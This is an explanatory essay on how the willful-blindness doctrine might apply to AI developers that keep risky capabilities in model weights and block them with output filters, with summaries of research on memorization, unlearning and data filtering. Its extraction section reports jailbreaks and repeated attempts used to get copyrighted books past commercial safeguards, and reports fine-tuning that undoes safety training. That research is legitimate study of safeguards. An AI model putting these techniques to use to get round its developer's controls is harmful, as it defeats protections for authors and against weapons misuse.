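# Output filters, retained capabilities and willful blindness: what an AI developer is taken to know

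## Weights, output filters and the legal degrees of knowledge

Willful blindness is a legal doctrine under which courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as though they knew it. The textbook case is a courier who strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately doesn't open it. Without the doctrine, the courier could keep the suitcase closed and escape any law that punishes only knowing conduct.

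AI developers have raised a new question for the doctrine of willful blindness. A company trains a language model, a program that writes text, and finds or suspects that the model can do things no customer should get from it, such as reciting a copyrighted song in full or giving serious help to someone who wants a biological weapon. Removing such an ability is difficult, and sometimes nobody knows how. So the company often leaves it in the model and adds software that blocks the unwanted answers. This software is called an output filter, or a "guardrail" in many court opinions, and the ability left in the model is called a retained capability.

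Defenders of output filters consider them a sensible precaution, like the guard on a circular saw, while critics say the developer is hiding capabilities it knows its model has. Which description fits, and whether "willful blindness" is the right charge, depends partly on how the technology works and partly on the legal claim.

### Why nobody can just delete a capability

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple computing nodes arranged in layers and connected to one another. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training sets these weights.

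*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains for lawyers how a language model generates text. A program splits the user's request into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through the model's layers, where the weights determine how strongly each node affects the next. The result is a probability for every token the model could produce next. The program picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "once upon a", a model whose training data included fairy tales will probably rank "time" first.

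The model never looks anything up. When it recites a song, it can do so because its weights make each word of the song very likely to follow the words before it. It uses the same weights for grammar, arithmetic and French.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deleting something from a model is nothing like deleting a row from a database. Nobody can point to the weights that hold one training document and wipe them. Engineers can remove the offending documents from the training data, where they are still separate items, and train a new model, but this is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights so that the model behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the material, but they offer weaker guarantees.

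Even full retraining can remove only material that someone can find in the data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of how to synthesize a toxic molecule, which may not be explained in any single document. A model can learn it from many separate texts, none of them alarming. They also note that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still have a model that draws something very like him, because these models generalize beyond the examples they were trained on.

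The weights contain more than vague statistical impressions. Cooper and Grimmelmann call a piece of training data memorized when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. On their account, memorization happens during training, before any user types a prompt, and extracting the text later only reveals what was already there. Cooper worked on both papers, and they are broadly compatible, since a song can be in the weights, in the sense that someone can extract it, even though no engineer can find where it is stored.

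### One request through a hosted model

Most people never work with the weights directly. They use a hosted model, which stays on the developer's computers and answers requests over the internet. The model is one component of the system they interact with. Suppose a customer asks such a system about a dangerous pathogen.

An input check may screen the request before the main model answers. This check is usually a classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts text into allowed and not allowed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one that reroutes flagged questions from Claude Fable 5, the stronger model, to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological capability.

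If the request gets through, the main model may still decline it because of refusal training, which is additional training that teaches a model to turn down certain requests. Refusal training changes the weights, but it usually affects what the model will do far more than what it could do. Developers know this because they measure the difference. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%. The higher score is an upper bound, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. OpenAI calculates it because the raw score can understate what the model is able to do.

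The output filter then examines the answer. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model trained for the purpose assigns the answer to a threat category, if any applies, and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the main model's internal activity as it writes. When they detect a suspicious pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

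Finally, the developer can keep records and act on them. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross a risk threshold and may restrict or ban them. Anthropic retains business customers' data for 30 days when they use its most capable models, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the models' launch. The developer can also relax the system's restrictions for people it has vetted, such as biologists at a research institute.

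Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions a diagram in the International AI Safety Report that shows such layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and the hope is that the holes do not line up.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two products of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows how separate the filter is from the capability. The two products have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organizations get direct access to Mythos 5.1.

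### What disappears when the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Most of the system just described doesn't apply to these open-weight models. The input check, output filter, records and account bans all run on the developer's computers, which someone who downloads the weights doesn't use. Developers sometimes release a content filter alongside the weights, as UK AISI notes, but whoever runs the model can leave it off.

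Refusal training is part of the weights and travels with them, but anyone willing to train the model a little further can undo it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives the example of the Chinese developer Z.ai, which can guard its own hosted service but not a copy on someone else's hardware, where the user can remove any safeguard. Researchers also keep finding jailbreaks for hosted models, which are prompts that get a model to answer despite its safeguards. The developer can patch a hosted model when that happens, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

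The choice between filtering a capability and removing it arises mainly for developers of hosted models. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, which argues for leaving dangerous material out of the training data instead, says suppression is plausibly effective only where users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors. A hosted model can also become an open one if someone steals its weights, and OpenAI lists specific controls against such theft.

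### Two examples

Two cases, one from copyright and one from biosecurity, bring out most of the legal differences.

In the lyrics example, a developer trains a model on a large part of the web, including many pages of song lyrics, and the model memorizes some of the songs. The developer offers the model as a hosted service, with a filter that compares each answer with a database of lyrics and blocks any answer too close to a real song.

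A well-known real case involves newspaper articles instead of songs. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Cooper and Grimmelmann recount that the newspaper had given ChatGPT the opening of an article, from one sentence to several paragraphs long, and ChatGPT had continued with hundreds of words almost identical to the original. OpenAI answered that this was misuse and not how people normally use the product. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by saying that one can find any article "in" a toothpick if one measures the toothpick in exactly the right way and translates the result. The joke implies that if the copied text comes entirely from the user's prompt, the model is a neutral tool and the user is responsible for the copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that this misdescribes the technology. A model that has memorized an article is far better at producing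 that article than at producing arbitrary text of the same length, whereas a toothpick has no special relationship to any article. They take no position on who should win the lawsuits.

In the biology example, a hosted model could give serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and a filter blocks such answers. This example is close to a real case, since Anthropic has published a finding that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that person couldn't find anywhere else. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the related Mythos 5 could significantly help even well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

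A memorized song is a particular text, so the developer can at least search the training data for it. Dangerous biological skill is more like the toxic-molecule pattern, because it is spread across a great deal of ordinary science. Someone may also claim that the developer wronged the songwriter as soon as the model memorized the song, whereas the biological capability harms nobody until a person uses it.

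### Precaution or concealment

The case for the filter is strongest in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones, and accepted the complaints that followed. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which cut the number of rerouted biology questions by about 85% in its tests. It argues that holding back the whole model until the safeguards were more precise would have delayed access for every user by weeks or months. It also points out that beneficial biology is hard to separate from harmful biology. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model trained without any knowledge of toxins would be no use for such work, whereas a developer can lift a filter just for vetted laboratories.

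Critics of filtering have their best case in copyright. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that neither guardrails nor unlearning can retroactively cure unlawful copying that was complete when the developer acquired the data and trained on it. They add that the weights may count as fixed copies.

The accusation of hiding something is also much more convincing for lyrics than for biology. Anthropic announced what its model could do in biology and then blocked it, so it is hard to argue that it was hiding the capability. A songwriter who wants to know whether a model has memorized her song can ask for it, but she gets a refusal, and she would probably get the same refusal if the model had never seen the song. Whatever the developer intended, the filter has removed the easiest evidence she could have gathered.

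### Direct and secondary liability

A court has to decide whose wrong it is dealing with before it asks what a developer knew. Liability is direct when the defendant committed the wrong, and secondary when the defendant must also answer for a wrong someone else committed. If putting a song into the weights is infringement, the developer infringed, so the claim is direct. If a user gets around the filter and publishes the lyrics, the user infringes, and any claim against the developer for that infringement is secondary. Prosecuting a developer for helping a user build a weapon would also rely on secondary liability. The victims could sue the developer for its own carelessness, which is a direct claim even though the user did the damage.

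The distinction matters because American criminal law usually requires a guiltier state of mind from the helper than from the person who commits the crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that most ordinary crimes require the offender to have acted knowingly. To be guilty of aiding and abetting, a helper must have taken some active step with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed.

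The guide also sorts the companies that might face charges by role. A creator trains the model. An operator is a creator that also runs the model as a service, and an integrator builds somebody else's model into its own product. Operators and integrators can often watch what users do. A creator that has published its weights and runs no service mostly can't, so it has less opportunity to learn about any particular misuse and less power to stop it.

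### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers grade states of mind by how much blame they carry. The table runs roughly from most to least, with the lyrics example alongside.

| Rung | Meaning | The developer in the lyrics example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | Wants users to get the songs without paying |
| Actual knowledge | Awareness that a fact is true or practically certain | Has watched the model recite the song in testing |
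| Willful blindness | Believing a fact highly probable and acting deliberately to avoid learning it | Strongly suspects memorization and cancels the test that would confirm it |
| Recklessness | Consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk | Sees a real danger of memorization and launches regardless |
| Reason to know | Holding information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact | Has a publisher's complaint on file, with examples, and draws no conclusion |
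| Should have known | Failing to learn what a reasonable person with a duty to inquire would have found | Never ran a test that its duty called for |
| Negligence | Taking less care than a reasonable person would | Launches without a filter when careful developers use one |
| Strict liability | No knowledge or carelessness needed | Holds an unlawful copy, and that is enough |

The ladder is a simplification. Negligence is a judgment about conduct more than about state of mind, and strict liability isn't a mental state at all. The terms "willfully" and "willful blindness" are also easy to confuse. In criminal copyright law, "willfully" can mean that the defendant knew the act was unlawful, according to Just Security. Willful blindness is instead a way of proving that a defendant knew certain facts.

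A claim that a developer "knew" must also specify what it knew. A developer can know that its model is able to help with a weapon without knowing that a particular customer is building one. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court rejected claims that social media companies had aided the terrorist group ISIS. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) attributes the decision partly to the difficulty of showing that the companies knew about the use of their platforms for the specific attack.

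A company may prefer to know less about its models if knowing more places it in a higher legal degree of knowledge. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of damages to discourage developers from investigating the risks of their models and from disclosing what they find. Willful blindness is one of the law's responses to this incentive. The lower degrees are another, because under them a company that should have investigated gains nothing by failing to do so.

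### One filter, several claims

Legal claims differ in the mental state they require, so the same filter can help a developer against one claim and hurt it against another. A prosecutor who alleges that the developer aided a biological attack has to prove purpose, and it is hard to argue that a company wanted what it was paying engineers to block. Where a claim requires only knowledge, the filter is more awkward for the developer, because somebody had to decide what it should catch. In a negligence suit, the filter counts as part of the care the developer took, and the dispute is over whether that care was enough. If a court holds that the weights contain an unlawful copy and that liability is strict, blocking the output doesn't undo the copy, although it may well keep further copies from reaching users.

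Willful blindness matters only to claims that require knowledge, and only when the plaintiff or prosecutor can't prove actual knowledge. It is therefore an odd charge against a developer that tested its model, found the songs and then built a filter to stop them, because that developer didn't avoid finding out. The charge better fits a developer that suspected the songs were there, installed a broad filter and decided not to test the model.

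## What filters and removal achieve

A developer that finds an unwanted capability in its model has four main ways to deal with it. Output filters and refusal training leave the capability in place but make it harder to reach. Unlearning is meant to remove the capability, and leaving data out of training is meant to keep the model from learning it, both with mixed success.

| Measure | What it changes | Cost in useful ability | Effect of further training |
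|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Which answers reach the user; the weights stay the same | Blocks some harmless answers | None on the filter itself, but a downloaded copy of the model runs without it |
| Refusal training | Which requests the model declines | Declines some harmless requests | Usually undoes it quickly |
| Unlearning | The weights, so that the material becomes hard to bring out | Can damage other abilities | Usually undoes it quickly |
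| Leaving data out | What the weights encode in the first place | Loses some neighbouring knowledge | Undoes it more slowly, and only with the right data |

Filters are also easy to add. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, notes that input and output filters need no training, whereas refusal training and data curation need a lot of computing power, large datasets and access to the training process. The survey also reports the view that refusal training often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities the model still has. The experiments on copyrighted books test that view most directly, because researchers can compare a model's output with a known text.

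### How likely a memorized passage is to come out

The program picks each token partly at random, so the same request can produce a song one time and something else the next. How often a passage comes out is therefore a more useful question than whether it can.

The chance that a model will continue a passage exactly as the original does is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each correct token in turn. If each of the next 50 tokens, or about 37 words, has a probability of 90%, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. That is far higher than the chance for a model that had never seen the passage, which would be practically zero because many of those tokens would have much lower probabilities.

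Repeated attempts raise the odds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a passage comes out once in every 1,000 attempts on average, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting it at least once, because 1 − 0.999^1000 is about 0.63. The chance is about 10% with 100 attempts and about 95% with 3,000. Hardly anyone would ask 3,000 times for a paragraph they could find elsewhere. But a service that received a million such requests from all its users would output the passage about 1,000 times, unless something blocked it.

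*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured these probabilities for 200 books and 14 models. The researchers took overlapping stretches of 100 tokens from each book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the chance that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that chance was at least 1 in 1,000. Anyone with the weights can calculate the probabilities directly, so the researchers needed one pass through the model per stretch instead of thousands of attempts. Their roughly 3,000 experiments took 394 days of processor time, or about three hours each.

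Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from a large collection of pirated books, but it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. About 91% of *Harry Potter* was in passages the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing, and 43% was in passages it had at least a 50% chance of reproducing. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book when given only the first few words of the first chapter.

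For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, the share was below 0.4% in every model tested. Companies that call memorization a rare bug and authors who call models giant copying machines can therefore both find support in the same experiment. Neither a low average nor a famous example is much evidence of how much a model has memorized of a particular book, such as Kadrey's.

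To check that they weren't mistaking lucky guesses for memorization, the researchers also ran the test on books published after the Llama models' training had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. In one of these books, no other passage had even a trillionth of the required probability.

These figures are for exact copies, and a copy with a few words changed can be much easier to get. Cooper and colleagues report that later work often recovered nearly exact versions of passages in a single try, even when the chance of an exact copy was 1 in 1,000. The 63% in the example above can therefore greatly understate the risk. It is a separate question whether a model that has memorized a book legally contains a copy of it. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to answer that question by asking how straightforward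 extraction is.

### Whole books from commercial systems

Open-weight models come without the developer's filters, so testing them doesn't reveal how well those filters work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each system the opening words of a book, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more if the reply was close enough to the original. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table gives their results for the first *Harry Potter* novel.

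| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Jailbreak needed to start | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes | $1.37 |

*Harry Potter* was one of the worst cases. The researchers tried 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama had memorized them heavily, and most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They extracted nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of which are still in copyright in the United States. They extracted neither the novel *The Duchess War* nor a control novel from any system. The control was published in July 2025, too recently for any of the models to have trained on it.

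The table doesn't rank the four companies. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each system, mostly reported the best run for each book, and say that their results don't support a general comparison. The systems are also from 2025, and their successors have different weights and safeguards.

The experiment shows that safeguards can make extraction harder without making it impossible. Getting GPT-4.1 to start reproducing *Harry Potter* took 5,179 attempts, compared with 258 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Gemini's guardrail against reciting copyrighted material interrupted the early runs, but the researchers found conditions under which they could still extract most of the book.

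GPT-4.1 had memorized more of the text than its low score suggests. The researchers recovered more when they started again at the beginning of each chapter, so the model's refusal had concealed some of what it had memorized. Its refusals were also partly random, so repeated attempts increase the chance of getting past a safeguard, just as they increase the chance of extracting memorized text.

Defenders of the companies can fairly argue that the practical harm is small, since nobody who wants to read *Harry Potter* needs to spend $120 and get around a safeguard to do it. Ahmed and colleagues quote an earlier remark that there are easier ways to pirate a book. The argument is weaker for Gemini and Grok, where extracting the text cost a few dollars and required no jailbreak to start. The researchers told all four companies about their findings on September 9, 2025, which may bear on what those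 companies later had reason to know. Ninety days later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### What fine-tuning brings back

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Businesses do it to adapt a model to their own work, and several developers sell it as a service. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) investigated whether fine-tuning could also bring back text that a model's safety training had suppressed.

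Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books not among the fine-tuning examples. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, the longest unbroken copy from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels led to about as much copying as fine-tuning on Murakami's on the one book used for that comparison, while machine-written stories led to much less. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books reactivates what the model had memorized in its original training.

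Their most useful comparison involves Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its weights before and after training it as an assistant. The researchers scored each version by the share of a book's words it reproduced in runs of at least five words. The original version scored up to 92%, with one run of 2,680 words. The assistant scored between 10.5% and 24.5%. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the assistant's scores rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

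The most widely noticed finding about the commercial models was that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that this figure is unsound. Cooper worked on both of the extraction studies described above and is unlikely to doubt that models memorize books. Cooper wrote the paper after questions from actual and prospective plaintiffs who wanted to cite the figure in court.

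Cooper objects that five matching words are too few to show memorization. Researchers normally require about 37 consecutive words, because short phrases turn up by coincidence. Cooper also objects that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages being tested. If a summary mentions that Ada and her brother left the lighthouse and walked to the harbour, a competent model may well write "Ada and her brother walked to the harbour" without having seen the novel. Liu and colleagues removed matches that copied five or more consecutive words from the summary, but this didn't remove sentences reassembled from scattered pieces of it.

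The third objection is that nobody ran the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Any apparent memorization found in those books would be a false alarm, so the test would have shown how many false alarms to expect.

Liu and colleagues' paper now includes two checks that partly answer these objections. One matches each book against text the models generated for unrelated books. The average score is about 11%, well below the 48.5% average for models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors. This check is not a full answer, because a summary of an unrelated book can't leak the words of the book being tested.

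The other check breaks the matches down by length. In the same Murakami tests, 77% of the matched words came from runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% from runs of 50 or more. By rough arithmetic, 3% to 6% of the average book meets the 37-word standard, far less than the headline figure suggests. Again, some books are far above the average. Runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which neither coincidence nor a leaky summary can believably explain.

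Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal memorized text in general. The remaining disagreement is over how much of a typical book fine-tuning recovers and whether the result could replace the original. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost about $11,500, and they produced scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book. This is a good argument against the idea that fine-tuning gives readers free novels, but it doesn't support a company's claim that its safety training has removed the text.

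Gemini's results also show an advantage of output filters over refusal training, because Google's filter still worked on the fine-tuned model. It often returned an empty answer with the title of the book and the position of the matching text. Liu and colleagues say the filter lowered some of Gemini's scores, and infer that Google keeps copies of those books to compare answers against.

### How long unlearning and missing data last

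The removal of dangerous knowledge is harder to test than the removal of a novel, because there is no single text to compare the output with, and researchers don't want to publish a working recipe. They usually measure a harmless substitute, such as how well a model answers exam questions about virology. They then fine-tune the model on relevant texts to see how quickly the missing knowledge comes back.

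Unlearning does badly on this test. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reviews earlier attempts to make safeguards resist such tampering and finds that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid them. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.) Fine-tuning can also undo a safeguard by accident. EleutherAI tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, and found that the protection rapidly stopped working when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats.

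Leaving the material out of the training data from the start lasts longer. EleutherAI trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. A simple program looked for suspicious terms in each document. One version of the filter dropped any document with enough of them, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

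The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about biological threats, they scored no better than guessing when the test didn't list the possible answers. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

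In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could now reverse EleutherAI's filtering for less than $100. Their own experiments used models that process protein sequences instead of sentences. Leaving virus proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance, using about $80 of computing time even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

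EleutherAI had already conceded that 10,000 steps is not very much, but it argues that good data may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless texts and questions it used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create, and a dangerous set would presumably require rarer expertise. Maiwald and colleagues accept that suitable data may not always be available. Leaving data out therefore protects best against people who lack the missing knowledge, and poorly against those who already have it in a form they can train on.

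Data filtering also fails when the model is given the missing information. EleutherAI gave its filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, and they used it about as well as an unfiltered model did. This matters for commercial products that can search the web, though EleutherAI points out that a person with the same search tool could find the abstract too, so the model may not add much. Combining filtered data with circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful document.

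Customers can't carry out many of these attacks on a hosted model, because they can't change the weights unless the developer sells fine-tuning. Removal is mainly useful as a backup. If a question gets past the filter or someone steals the weights, a model that never learned the answer can reveal less.

### Where harmful and useful knowledge overlap

A developer has to find material before leaving it out of the training data, and a model can learn from very little. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional scraps, such as a quoted sentence, in the English web pages it trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this example to argue that removing whole documents is too crude. A filter that keeps every mostly harmless document will miss the scraps, and one strict enough to catch them will also remove a lot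 of harmless text.

The researchers then tried removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. The filter had to judge words in context, since "virus" can appear in a medical article or in one about computer security. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, removing tokens set back medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. Scores on two sets of medical exam questions fell to roughly the level of guessing.

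Biology scores fell slightly as well, although other sciences were unaffected. Rathi and Radford deliberately chose two neighbouring subjects, and the loss occurred where they overlap. Medicine and biology are still easier to separate than vaccine design and weapon design, which may require many of the same facts about the same virus. A more accurate classifier doesn't solve that problem, because the same sentence is both useful and dangerous, and the developer has to decide which users should lose it.

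The same experiments give the clearest comparison between unlearning and leaving data out. Rathi and Radford applied a leading unlearning method to their models and measured how much medical text it took to restore the knowledge. In the largest model, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning. After removal of whole documents, it took only 1.5 times as many, so much of the advantage of leaving data out depends on how precisely the developer filters.

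They also tested whether a model ignorant of a subject can learn to refuse questions about it. Token removal made refusal training work better. The model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary requests. The model trained without whole documents had trouble telling medical questions from ordinary requests. A developer can therefore combine careful data filtering with refusal training.

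Overlap also causes mistakes in output filters, but these are easier to reverse. Anthropic could narrow its filter for Fable 5 after launch, whereas a developer that had left the same biology out of the training data would have to retrain the model, or at least train it further on the missing material.

Researchers have proposed ways to make removal more flexible. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights from the public model and keep a complete version for trusted users. EleutherAI suggests keeping the knowledge out of the model altogether and giving trusted users a separate database, which would make the filtered model's ability to use documents an advantage.

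Popular songs can be hard to remove completely because they appear in many places, even though each one is a definite text and so looks much easier to remove. One model that Cooper and colleagues tested, Microsoft's Phi 4, had not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete famous quotations from one such book, presumably because it had seen the quotations elsewhere. A developer that deletes a lyrics website from its data may likewise miss the chorus in reviews, forum posts and fan pages. It would have to search for the lyrics themselves, and a search for exact matches would miss misquotations.

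Filtering data also seems to work better for facts than for habits. EleutherAI compared its results with studies in which removing toxic text from training data did not reliably make models harder to provoke into toxic answers. The group suspects that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any special information.

The main reason for caution about all of these removal experiments is that the models were small. The largest had 6.9 billion weights, compared with 405 billion in the Llama model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned. The trend with size is partly encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect in larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues, and in the protein experiments the removed capability was also harder to restore in larger models. But none of these studies tested a model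 capable enough to give serious help with a weapon, which is the kind of model for which a court might have to decide whether leaving the capability in place was careless.

The leading developers could supply some of the missing evidence. By August 2025, several had said that they filtered harmful material out of their training data, but according to EleutherAI, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it had worked.

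## Willful blindness: the test and the case against filters

A developer that never checks what its model has retained may have other priorities, or it may prefer not to know. Courts have long dealt with people who prefer not to know, mostly in cases about drugs in cars and suitcases.

### From closed eyes to a legal rule

The leading American decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), traces the doctrine of willful blindness to English law of around 1860. In 1882 a U.S. federal judge told jurors it was a "great misapprehension" to think that people could close their eyes to every source of information and then plead ignorance. In 1899 the Supreme Court accepted a similar idea in a case about a bank officer who certified checks for more than the customer's balance. The Court said such an officer acted willfully if he purposely kept himself ignorant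 of whether the money was there.

The doctrine has since gained other names. Simons (2022) lists "willful ignorance", "conscious avoidance", "deliberate indifference" and the "ostrich" instruction (an instruction is a judge's explanation of the law to the jury).

Many American lawyers call a jury instruction on willful blindness a *Jewell* instruction, after *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. Jewell noticed a secret compartment behind the rear seat but didn't open it. The compartment held 110 pounds of marijuana. The trial judge told jurors they could convict even if Jewell didn't know about the drugs, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

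Nine of the thirteen appeal judges upheld the conviction. They reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not certain of. They also worried that drug traffickers would exploit any rule that made deliberate ignorance a defense.

The judges relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a set of criminal laws drafted as a model for the states. Under that section, a person knows a fact if he is aware that it is highly probable, unless he actually believes it to be false. The section doesn't mention avoiding knowledge, and scholars disagree about whether it applies only when someone has done so. Husak and Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, read it as covering only willful ignorance, while another commentator they cite reads it as a general definition of knowledge.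 On the general reading, a developer that thinks its model has very probably memorized a song already knows that the model has done so, even if the developer never avoided checking.

Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, dissented in *Jewell*. He preferred the Code's wording and thought the trial judge had left out its safeguards. In his example, a mother on holiday in Mexico gives her child a gift-wrapped package, and the child decides to take it home without finding out what is inside. The child has a conscious purpose not to learn the truth, but is innocent unless he is aware that the package very probably contains drugs.

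The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes the safeguards Kennedy wanted. Jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the fact was true and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They can't find knowledge on this basis if the defendant actually believed the opposite, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". The court has also approved a version of the instruction outside smuggling cases, for a defendant who avoided learning whether the ceilings of a condominium contained asbestos.

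### The deep-fryer case

*Global-Tech* concerned a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. The French company SEB patented it in the United States in 1991. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a manufacturer in Hong Kong, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The SEB fryer carried no American patent markings because it was made for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

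SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other retailers to infringe. Pentalpha replied that it hadn't known about the patent until April 1998, when it heard that SEB had sued Sunbeam, and SEB had no direct evidence that it had. The lower appeals court thought it enough that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" of a patent. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too loose but ruled for SEB anyway, because the evidence met a stricter one. A defendant is willfully blind to a fact if:

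1. the defendant personally believes it highly probable that the fact exists, and
2. the defendant takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

Under this test, awareness of some risk isn't enough, and neither is indifference to it. The Court wanted "active efforts" to avoid knowing.

Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, was named as an inventor on many American patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack American patent markings. The company had researched the market, where SEB's fryer was selling well. The Court gave the most weight to Sham's decision not to tell the lawyer about SEB's fryer. It could imagine no motive for this except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability". When asked whether the lawyer would have done better had he known about the fryer, Sham said only that a patent search isn't an easy job.

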